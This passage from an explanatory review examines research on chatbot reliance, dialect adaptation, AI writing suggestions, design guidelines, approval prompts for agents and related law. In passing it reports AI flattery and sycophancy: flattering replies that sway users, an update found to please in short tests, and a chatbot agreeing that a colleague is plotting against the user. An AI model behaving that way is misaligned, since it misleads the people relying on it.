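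Under those definitions, a person is attached to a chatbot only if they want to stay close to it, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use involves losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for comfort may meet none of these criteria. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the app.

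The review is a good reason not to treat every regular user as a victim, and it supports the complaint that overriding users can be paternalistic. But it doesn't rule out attachment or addiction to chatbots. It covered few studies, some of them on robots or older scripted chatbots, and it describes its selection as non-exhaustive. A chatbot can also harm someone who isn't addicted to it, for example by giving a single piece of bad advice that ends a friendship.

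Self-reports add to the uncertainty. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students treated the chatbot like a companion in their conversations, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. A high score on a questionnaire can also be linked to both benefits and risks. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed an attachment scale with 1,259 people and found that higher scores were associated with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive wellbeing.

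### Later outcomes that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether approval is a good guide by comparing users' immediate ratings of a chatbot with what happens to them later. The outcome to measure depends on why they used the chatbot.

| What the user wanted | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a personal decision or message | Whether the user would do the same again, and whether the message still sounds like them | A few weeks later |
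| An opinion about events or another person | Whether predictions based on the reply came true | When the events can be checked |
| Company or comfort | Social connection, time with other people, and control over use | Six to twelve months later |

A company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two models, one trained partly on immediate ratings and one trained without them. Suppose users rated the first model higher. If its users also did at least as well as the other group on the later outcomes, approval would be a good guide for that kind of use. If they had more regrets or fewer friends, the company would have evidence for overriding their immediate preferences. Bad luck can spoil good decisions, but random assignment should spread it evenly between the groups.

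People who hold false beliefs may never regret them, so the researchers should check users' predictions against events as well as measuring regret. For example, if a chatbot agrees that a colleague is plotting to have the user fired, the researchers could ask the user what they expect to happen in the next three months and then see whether it does.

The trial would need many users if researchers relied on transcripts. At the rate in the Claude study, they would have to read about 560,000 conversations with each model to find 100 in which someone had apparently acted against their own values. About 0.57% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed signs of some kind of actual disempowerment, so a trial limited to those topics would need only about 17,500 conversations per model to find 100 such cases. Contacting users afterwards could reduce the number further, by reaching people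 who regretted a message but never told the chatbot.

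## Should a model adapt its language to the user's group?

An average rating can also hide that a chatbot's manner suits some groups better than others. People who want fairer models agree that a chatbot should answer everyone equally well, but disagree about whether it should talk to everyone the same way.

The case for adapting is that no way of speaking is neutral. A chatbot that always answers in standard American English sounds like some of its users, and the rest have to adjust to it. The case for a single style is that a chatbot can only guess a user's group, for example from their grammar, and a wrong guess could insult them. Even a correct guess reveals little about how that person wants a machine to address them. A single style also makes it easier to check that people who ask the same question get equally good answers.

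### Understanding, replying and choosing

A chatbot can understand a dialect without replying in it, and it can limit dialect replies to users who ask for them. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with customers chasing a late parcel. One writes in Indian English and asks the company to "prepone" the delivery (bring it forward), while another, from northern England, suspects that "summat were up wi' the courier". A modern model understands both but answers in standard American English. Painter and colleagues argue that not every speaker needs a reply in their own dialect, but all should have the option.

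A chatbot that misunderstands users needs a different remedy from one that replies in the wrong manner. When Amazon's assistant Rufus stumbled over questions that left out "is", the problem was understanding, and a reply in African American English would not have helped. If a chatbot understands the question but imitates the user badly, or without being asked, the problem is how it replies. Improving understanding is much less controversial than imitating users, because nobody benefits from being misunderstood.

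Current chatbots do not treat all varieties alike. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in several other varieties. They then measured how much the replies changed with the request, ignoring phrases the model had copied:

convergence ratio = difference in dialect features between the replies / difference in dialect features between the requests

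A ratio of 0 means the replies were equally standard, and 1 means they differed as much as the requests did. Across five deployed chatbots, the ratio was at most 0.009 for African American English, but 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. Companies that defend a single manner therefore only partly provide it in their products.

Language models rarely use African American English, mostly because of their default behaviour. By default, the open model OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at under 1% of their rate in authentic text, but this rose to 57% of that rate when the model was asked to reply in the user's variety. Training may reinforce the default, since the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested favoured replies in mainstream English.

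### How suggestions change what people write

A single standard can affect users' own writing as well as what they read. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key. Nobody had told the model to write like an American, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

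| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indians and Americans both took about a third less time with suggestions, and the small difference between them could be chance. The paper's claim that Americans gained more productivity holds only per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions for a similar time saving, either because each one was less useful to them or because they accepted some they didn't need. The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in more of their texts (63.5%, against 59.4%). But the researchers tested this difference on 100 resamples of the same data, a method that can make almost any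 difference look significant.

The evidence on style is stronger. Suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. They moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. Software trained to tell the two groups' texts apart was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails about leave, which didn't call for mentioning food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed how people wrote as well as which subjects they chose. Better grammar does not explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

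Two descriptions of Diwali show the cultural detail that can get lost when people write with a model's suggestions. A participant who had no suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks but no goddess, and called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. Different people wrote the two texts, so the second writer might have left out the goddess without suggestions too. Three Indian participants who had suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but these numbers are too small to show that the model changed anyone's preferences.

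Some writers may welcome a more American style, for instance when they apply to an American company. The model offered it but had no information about whether they wanted it.

### Email drafts in an unfamiliar style

A complete AI draft can change how people write more than short suggestions do, and the change isn't always towards American habits. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language, one asking a favour, one disagreeing with a decision and one refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email without AI. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini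 2.5 Flash.

The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and "would it be possible to". When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. The table shows how the drafts changed this.

| Change in markers per 100 words | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

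Drafts in the unfamiliar style changed Japanese people's emails about 16 times as much as drafts in the familiar style, and Americans' emails about nine times as much. On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. When people send a draft almost unchanged, their emails differ more from their usual style if the draft does, so the larger change does not mean that they found the unfamiliar style more persuasive.

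The shift was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style and analysed only people who had asked for both. That included 97% of the Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to express themselves. Participants also never sent the emails. A Japanese employee writing to a real supervisor might have added more apologies to a blunt draft.

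Still, the study supports adapting to the language and setting of a message. Models already do this to some extent, since drafts from Japanese prompts contained 10.5 of the markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 in drafts from English prompts. The study offers weaker support for adapting to nationality, because a Japanese person writing to an American client may want the direct version.

### When a chatbot uses the user's sociolect

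*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users trust and rely on a chatbot more when it uses their sociolect. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, a way of speaking associated with LGBTQ+ people in the United States. They watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. Participants could use its response or choose "I'll figure it out myself".

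The main comparisons included only people who had recognised the sociolect.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Slightly higher with standard English | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English | Lower with standard English |
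| Sense of connection with the assistant | No significant difference | Higher with Queer slang |
| Overall preference | Standard English | Neither |

The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the assistant that used standard English, but only the result for African American English speakers was statistically significant, and that difference was small (0.12 standard deviations). The findings are good evidence against assuming that imitating a group's language will please its members or make them rely on the assistant more, but they don't show that both groups reject such imitation.

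The experiment also can't show which language style leads to better decisions. The researchers left the answers out of the assistant's replies so that people would react only to its style. Participants who accepted more replies in standard English were more willing to rely on the assistant, but they were not more likely to be right.

Many objections were to the mimicry itself and would remain even if the imitation were flawless. A sociolect can show that a speaker belongs to a community, and a chatbot doesn't belong to any community. One participant disliked an AI using African American English, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Another thought the Queer slang version was mocking LGBT people.

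Other participants objected to the quality of the imitation. GPT-4 had translated the replies, and for Queer slang it imitated celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul, whose stage speech is more exaggerated than most conversation. One participant said, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." Others enjoyed it, including one who liked "being called diva". In the African American English group, more than one person in five failed to recognise the intended contrast or pass the screening, although the researchers had asked other people to check the phrases beforehand.

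People may also have learned to associate standard English with competence. One participant thought the standard English assistant sounded "like an intelligent being", while the other assistant didn't seem to know "proper English". The task probably strengthened this association, because its factual questions were written in standard English. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed partly because many people learn African American English at home as children, whereas people usually pick up Queer slang later.

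### Why a preference for standard English does not settle fairness

These preferences are a good reason not to impose a sociolect on its speakers, but they don't show that current models treat those speakers fairly. Participants never had to ask the assistant a question in their own words. Someone can prefer answers in standard English and still get worse answers because the model misreads their question or, as in the tests with invented biographies, treats them as less educated.

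The preference for standard English may also reflect unfair treatment elsewhere. A person whose teachers and employers penalised African American English has good reason to consider standard English safer in a formal setting. Designers should respect that choice, but it is weak evidence that the person would still prefer standard English if nobody penalised the dialect.

Finally, the experiment compared standard English with only one attempt at imitation, and a better one could change the result. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better than standard ones, even among speakers of the dialect, but people preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Participants judged other people's conversations with the chatbots, so they may have felt less involved than they would in their own.

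### Telling users about the assistant's values

Designers could instead leave the model's language unchanged and tell users that it may not share their values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried this with 149 people in India and the United States, using writing tasks similar to Agarwal and colleagues'. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values, such as how important family, work and religion are, and showed participants its answers as bar charts.

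One group saw the charts before writing, and a second saw them after answering the same questions about their own values. A third saw the model's answers next to their own, while a control group saw no charts. The share of text that came from the AI was about 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw the charts, but only the first group, which saw the model's values without first considering their own, relied on it significantly less than the control group (24% of the text, against 36%). The difference appeared among both Indians (36%, against 51%) and Americans (11%, against 22%).

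That group's texts also became more varied and personal. About 60% contained personal stories or specific details, compared with 39% in the control group. But in the other two groups that saw the charts, texts were on average more alike than in the control group. Gao and colleagues had expected the direct comparison to work best. They suggest it may have made the AI seem more like a person, or reduced people's values to something too simple to be useful.

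The main result is promising but less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated each person's two texts as independent. The charts also had little to do with the suggestions, most of which were neutral on the values shown. People seem to have responded to the idea that the assistant had values, much as they might respond to a general warning. The study did not measure whether they rejected suggestions that suited them badly and kept useful ones.

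A more specific notice might help them do that. An email assistant could mark a sentence as unusually blunt for a message to a Japanese supervisor and offer an alternative. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, telling users about a bias does not remove it. The people whom the default suits least would still have to do the extra work.

### Letting the user choose

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 judge African American English written by language models. Survey participants tended to want control over a chatbot's language. They generally preferred mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. When models were given suitable prompts and examples, the judges rated the output about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. Models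 can therefore avoid poor imitation, but even authentic African American English can be unwelcome from a machine.

A user who chooses a dialect may still not want the chatbot to copy how they write. In *DialectLLM* (2026), people judged how a model should respond in their dialect. In 53% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dialect, they preferred a more restrained version to one that used the features of users' speech. One participant objected to an assistant saying "ye" or "youse". A setting with a few sample replies would let people compare the styles before choosing one.

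It is hard to train a model to offer this choice reliably. Kou and colleagues trained a small model to prefer replies in African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The model began to insert dialect into replies to people who had written in standard English, and it used Singlish features at 2.6 times the user's own rate. A more careful method largely fixed both problems, but the resulting model still used 0.68 dialect features per 100 words when users explicitly asked for standard English.

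Scoring replies by counting dialect features can also reward exaggeration. Painter and colleagues found that the training method that optimized most aggressively for these features did not produce the replies people judged most dialectal. Developers who want a model to write in a dialect should therefore have speakers of that dialect judge its replies.

Asking users to choose also places some burden on them, and many never change a default. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing tools ask users for samples of their writing and adapt to those. This would fit each person better than guessing from nationality, since people in the same group have different habits and ways of solving problems. But users would have to share more of their writing, and those who want help sounding different would still need a way to turn the adaptation off.

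### A study that would separate the effects

No study has yet separated the benefits of a chatbot understanding a dialect, replying in it and letting the user choose. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning speakers of African American English to use one of four versions of a chatbot for several weeks.

| Version | Understanding of the dialect | Language of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As in the current model | Standard English |
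| Better understanding | Improved | Standard English |
| Automatic matching | Improved | African American English |
| User's choice | Improved | Whichever the user selects, with standard English as the default |

Participants should write their own questions, both factual and personal, as they normally would. Other speakers of the dialect should check that the replies sound natural and that adapting the language hasn't changed the advice. The researchers would measure how many answers were correct, how often participants followed right and wrong ones, and whether participants felt respected. Including a group of standard-English speakers who use the ordinary version would show how large the gap in quality was before the model adapted its language.

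If better understanding closed most of that gap, developers could make their models much fairer without making them imitate users. Automatic matching might make people feel more respected but also more willing to accept wrong answers. Basoah and colleagues' results suggest that it might instead lower reliance. It would then matter whether people rejected more wrong answers in particular or simply more answers overall.

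To find out whether choice matters in itself, the researchers should ask all participants at the start which language they would like for each kind of question. Some people without a choice would get the language they wanted by chance. If people with a choice were no more satisfied than this group, the benefit would come from getting the language they wanted, and a good default could provide that for many users. If people with a choice were more satisfied, having control would be valuable even to those who never switched from standard English.

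## Which principles have been shown to work in real products?

Designers can't wait for every such study, so they often turn to published principles, which people sometimes cite as if researchers had proved them. What counts as proof depends on the question. For example, four kinds of evidence could support the advice to tell users how often a chatbot makes mistakes, and each could exist without the next.

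| Kind of evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Designers understand the advice and can find products that follow it |
| Ratings of described products | People say they would prefer a product that followed it |
| Behaviour in experiments | People reject more wrong answers and still follow the right ones |
| Outcomes in use | Fewer customers lose money or miss treatment because of a wrong answer |

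### What the main sets of advice say

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, condensed more than 20 years of research and industry advice into 18 guidelines. At the start, a product should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong. During use, it should interrupt at suitable times, show relevant information, follow social norms and avoid reinforcing stereotypes. When it is wrong, users should be able to dismiss it, correct it or find out why it did what it did. Over time, it should learn from what users do, change cautiously and tell them about the changes.

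The researchers checked the list in three rounds, which included asking specialists in human-computer interaction to look for popular products that followed or broke each guideline. The specialists found the guidelines clear and could find examples. This shows that the guidelines describe recognisable features of real products, but it doesn't show whether following them makes users better off.

Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that such advice fits generative AI poorly. Developers can't easily "make clear what the system can do" when they haven't discovered all of its abilities and the same request can produce a different answer each time. The IBM team proposed six principles instead. Three revise older advice: design responsibly, help users form an accurate idea of how the system works, and encourage appropriate trust and reliance.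 The other three address outputs that vary, work that the user and the system create together, and outputs that may be imperfect.

Weisz and colleagues developed the principles from earlier research and designers' feedback, compared them with existing applications, and had two teams use them while designing generative AI products. Using the principles in design work is a stronger test than asking experts to read a list, because a team soon finds out which advice is too vague to act on. But it doesn't measure whether the resulting products help people make better decisions. Even good advice may not reach products. Weisz and colleagues cite a study in which 500 companies' websites followed, on average, only 5.5 of 11 common web design guidelines.

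Microsoft's later advice focuses on reliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) reviewed about 50 papers and recommended four strategies: transparency about what the system can and can't do, relevant explanations, conveying uncertainty, and cognitive forcing. Much of this advice is based on how people behaved in experiments, so it has better support than advice based only on expert agreement.

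The same experiments show why the advice is hard to apply. In one, background facts reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%, but made people more confident in their own judgement when the facts were wrong. In another, highlighting uncertain words more than doubled people's accuracy when a model gave them wrong information about cars, but a similar method did not significantly help programmers. In Villavicencio and colleagues' later experiment with medical questions, highlighting increased agreement with the AI. Passi and colleagues warn that each strategy can backfire and that using all of them may overload people, so they advise companies to test a few with users.

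They also question whether experiments should judge reliance by the correctness of each answer. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, it is sensible to accept the system's, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. A standard experiment would count that occasion as over-reliance. Passi and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to judge reliance by whether the user could have expected the system to do better than they would.

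### The test with 1,043 people

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) tested the 18 Microsoft guidelines on members of the public. Two of the four researchers had helped write the guidelines. They ran a separate experiment for each guideline, in which American online workers read about two fictional products called Kelso and Ione. The products were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. Participants rated how much they would trust each product and how in control they would feel, among other things, and then chose the one they would prefer to use.

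All the products were office software with an AI feature, such as an email program that holds back notifications. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and few of the features resembled a language model. Two experiments failed because participants did not notice the intended difference. The other 16 included 1,043 people who had read the descriptions carefully, and 904 of them (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table shows some of the comparisons.

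| Guideline | Product that followed it | Product that broke it | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear what the system can do | Listed what a presentation coach would comment on | Promised to improve the user's style | 86% |
| Show contextually relevant information | Explained acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | Gave a standard list of meanings | 61% |
| Match relevant social norms | "Consider using…" | "You made a mistake. Replace with…" | 74% |
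| Mitigate social biases | Showed doctors and chief executives of different genders and skin tones | Showed no women or people of colour | 94% |
| Support efficient dismissal | Had a button to hide suggestions | Had no way to hide them | 92% |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation | Offered none | 98% |

A preference for explanations reveals little about how they affect reliance, even if almost everyone shares it. Participants read that the product had a button for getting an explanation, but they never saw an explanation. In the experiment with Theta, participants who did see explanations became more likely to accept wrong answers.

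Some participants had good reasons for preferring the product that broke the guideline. One liked the standard list of acronyms because a mistake would be easier to spot there than in a single tailored definition. Thirteen of the 18 people who chose the blunter writing assistant liked its tone, and one said that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". Wording that follows the guideline might protect that person better, even though they preferred the blunter assistant.

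Half of the participants in each experiment read that the products worked well "most of the time", and the other half read that they "sometimes worked well". This difference rarely changed the effect of following a guideline. Following the guidelines often increased trust, and it seems to have done so whether or not the product was reliable. That is a problem for calibration, which requires people to trust less reliable products less.

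One of the two experiments that failed was meant to test the guideline most relevant to reliance, which is to make clear how well the system works. One product introduced its suggestions as "designs you might like" and the other as "designs you will like". Of the 60 people who read carefully, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the changed word but did not take it as a clue to how well the product worked, so the guideline went untested. This suggests that a single hedging word is too subtle to show users that a system makes mistakes.

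### Who gained from the guidelines

A preference of 87% could hide a group that the guidelines did not help. In *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*, Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 of the participants to check for such a group. They looked at five ways people differ in using technology: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, whether they use technology for its own sake or to get a job done, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering.

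The researchers split the participants in each experiment at the median for attitude to risk and compared ten ratings of the two products, which gave 160 comparisons across the 16 experiments.

| Who rated the guideline-following product significantly higher | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups | 75 |
| Only people who tolerate risk | 27 |
| Only people who avoid risk | 13 |
| Neither group | 44 |
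| Neither, and people who tolerate risk rated it lower | 1 |

The other four styles gave similar totals. There are too many significant results to be due to chance. If the guidelines made no difference, about 16 of the 320 tests behind the table would be significant, but 191 were. Individual results are less certain because the main analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

Anderson and colleagues call a product more inclusive of a group if that group rates it higher than the alternative. By this definition, a product can become more inclusive of everyone while the gap between groups stays the same or grows. Their earlier analysis of the same experiments, *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (2021), looked for gaps that closed. It found only four cases in which people who avoid risk and people who tolerate it differed significantly in their responses to the product that broke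 the guidelines but not to the one that followed them. Even in those four cases, a gap may still exist without being statistically significant. The evidence that following the guidelines pleases most groups is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes their experiences equal.

Products that learned from the user's own data were the clearest exception to the general improvement. One was the email program that held back notifications when it detected that the user was busy. People who tolerate risk rated it higher on nine of the ten measures, but people who avoid risk rated it higher on only four. About a quarter of the risk-avoiding group worried that the program would misjudge what they were doing or invade their privacy, compared with about a tenth of the risk-tolerant group. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations raise the same issue, so although memory makes answers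 more relevant, it may mainly attract people who are already comfortable with the technology.

Anderson and colleagues also conclude that control over a product matters to everyone, because the five experiments with the most widespread gains gave users more control. This explanation fits the button for hiding suggestions well but the image search less well, since people had an obvious reason to prefer results that included women and people of colour, whether or not those results gave them more control.

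Problem-solving styles differed by age and gender. Men were more likely than women to tolerate risk, feel confident with computers and learn by tinkering. The researchers hope that looking at these styles will make unequal results easier to fix. A team that learns that women dislike a feature may not know what to change, but if it also learns that cautious users don't know what happens to their data, it can tell them. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that differences in style cause the unequal results between men and women.

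The sample also left out many of the people AI systems serve worst. Participants needed experience with the type of software described, 91% already found such software useful, and 82% supported the development of AI. They could all read the descriptions in English. The results do not show how the guidelines affect people who write in another dialect or use a screen reader.

### What three product teams found and fixed

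In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues followed three teams as they looked for parts of their products that would exclude some users. All three products involved AI, but none was a language model. One explained how an AI system played a larger version of noughts and crosses. Another, already in use across an American state, predicted when cold weather would damage grapevines. The third was a prototype that would advise farmers when to water their vines.

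The teams used a method called GenderMag, in which designers go through a task one step at a time from an invented user's point of view. All three teams chose "Abi", who avoids risk, lacks confidence with computers, gathers plenty of information before acting and uses technology only to get things done. At each step, they asked whether Abi would know what to aim for, what to do and whether it had worked.

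They found 83 problems and fixed 47. The most common problem, with 27 cases, was information that Abi would struggle to interpret. In another 12, Abi would not know how to act on the information. For example, the irrigation team had marked when to water with a coloured rectangle on a graph of soil moisture. They realised that Abi might not understand what the rectangle was for and so might never point the cursor at it to get the advice. They replaced it with a picture of a tap.

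The most useful finding for reliance is that the teams found 54 problems in their first five sessions without once considering that Abi might doubt the AI's output. The researchers then changed the method so that teams had to consider separately what Abi would do if she believed the output and if she didn't. The frost team discovered that a farmer who doubted a prediction had nothing to do next, because the product offered no way to check it. A team member said, "The assumption is that you believe me," and explained that they had never looked at it that way.

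Much of the research on reliance tries to make people more sceptical, but scepticism is of little use when a product gives them no way to act on it. That would be a serious fault in a chatbot. Any company could ask in its design reviews what a doubtful user would do next, and this takes little effort.

The 83 problems were the teams' predictions about an invented person, so they don't show how many real users would have struggled. Researchers tested only the game team's changes on users. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, gave 69 people with no background in AI either the original version or the improved one. Participants watched two AI players compete in three games, predicted one player's moves, and described how that player made its decisions.

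| | Original version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 |
| Average score for understanding the AI | 109.12 | 129.06 |
| Gap between women's and men's scores | Larger | 45% smaller |
| Accuracy in predicting the AI's next move | No worse, and possibly better | No improvement |

People who used the improved version had more than four times the odds of noticing that the AI ignored its opponent's moves, and were less likely to conclude that it was playing at random. Changes made for cautious users therefore seem to have helped participants in general.

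The evidence for this is fragile. The difference in understanding only just reached significance (p = 0.0489) in a one-sided test, which can detect an improvement but not a decline. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The score also depended on how often participants made correct and incorrect points, so people who wrote more could score higher without understanding more.

The predictions are a greater concern. Hamid and colleagues report that the changes appear to have made people worse at predicting the AI's next move, while Anderson and colleagues, in the later account, report no significant difference. In both accounts, participants got better at explaining the AI but not at predicting it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to anticipate when it will go wrong, so being better able to explain how it works may not be enough.

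### When a good model does not help its users

An accurate model can also fail to help the people who use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify what was wrong and decide what kind of care to seek. People with help from leading models did worse than the same models alone, and no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

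The second comparison is more damaging because the chatbot in this study did not improve on the alternative. People often get less out of a tool than an expert could, but a tool that improves on the alternative may still be worth having. A hospital that chose a chatbot because it scored well on tests would have expected a benefit that its patients did not receive.

Passing information between a person and a model creates several opportunities for failure. Suppose a model identifies the right condition in 90% of cases when it has all the relevant details. If only 60% of users provide those details, and 80% of them pick out the right condition from the model's suggestions, the overall success rate is:

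0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 43%

These numbers are invented and assume that the model never succeeds without the details. A perfect model would raise the success rate only to 48%, whereas getting every user to provide the details would raise it to 72%. A chatbot that asks about missing symptoms might therefore help more than one with more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues did not test a remedy like this.

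The gap may have narrowed since the study, because newer models could be better at asking for the information they need. To find out, a company has to watch people use the product as well as test the model, and preferably compare them with a group that doesn't use it. The study's participants were also working through scenarios, and patients worried about their own symptoms might describe them more fully or be more inclined to believe a reassuring answer.

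### Testing designs in use

Evidence from products in ordinary use is the scarcest kind. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on the AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients, students and employees, and concluded that few studies directly examine how people doubt, check and rely on them in real settings. One of the 18 studies they list is a field experiment in which management consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, including tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment varied whether the consultants were trained to write prompts, so it tested training rather than a feature of the product.

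Audits such as the one of Amazon's Rufus can reveal a fault in a real product, but to show that a remedy works, a company has to give it to some users and not to others. An airline could do this more easily than the maker of a general chatbot, because it can check answers against its own policy. It could show half its customers a link to the relevant rule next to each answer, then count how many opened the link and how many later bought a ticket because of a wrong answer. It could test a warning the same way.

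A reminder to take a break is harder to evaluate. Many users might close the chatbot when the reminder appears and come back ten minutes later, so the company would need to track their total use over several weeks and ask whether they were sleeping better or seeing more of their friends. It would also have to accept that a successful reminder might reduce the time people spend on its product. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that a feature's popularity in a short test does not establish that it is good for users.

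### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, often require the user's approval before taking an action. Advocates of friction recommend adding it at moments like this, when a mistake could do damage. The approval step protects users only if they read the request.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of whether they read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would cause harm. Someone who approves everything without reading has an approval rate of 100%. Someone who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones has an approval rate of 99%. The rates are almost the same, although only the second person prevented the harm.

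The example also shows why careful users may not stay careful. For each harmful action they catch, they have to stop for 99 harmless ones, like an operator whose alarm is nearly always false. If the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo, it would interrupt less often and each request would deserve more attention. That would work only if the developers classified the actions correctly.

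A company could measure review directly by recording whether users open the details of a request and how long they look at them. Time on screen is ambiguous, because a user may have stepped away. A better test would be to insert a few requests that a careful user should refuse, and have the software block the action if the user approves it. Users would need to agree to this in advance, and frequent tests would add to the interruptions. But the company would learn how often people approve something harmful, which it can't tell from the overall approval rate.

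### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. A chatbot that answers general questions does not usually count as high-risk.

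The power to reverse a decision matters, because users who doubted the frost team's product could do nothing about it. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. General warnings also make people aware that a system can be wrong, and they have had weak and mixed effects in experiments. A company could meet the awareness requirement with a training session and still have staff who approve nearly everything. Passi and colleagues note that when a policy relies on human oversight, over-reliance makes it harder for the overseer to find and correct mistakes.

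Article 50 applies more widely, requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to make AI-generated content identifiable. This supports honesty, since people have a reasonable interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine. However, disclosure should not be relied on to protect people from bad advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written them as when they thought a person had.

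Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles would apply to most systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

A company may have to pay for errors even if it warns customers about the risk. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own misleading answer. The tribunal rejected this argument. It also found that having the correct rule on another page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no particular reason to think that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it does not bind courts elsewhere.

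Professionals who use AI have less excuse than customers for not checking its output. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for submitting documents with citations that an AI system had invented. The courts treated these as failures to check the work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. A lawyer has the training and databases to look up a case, but an airline passenger may have only what the airline tells them.
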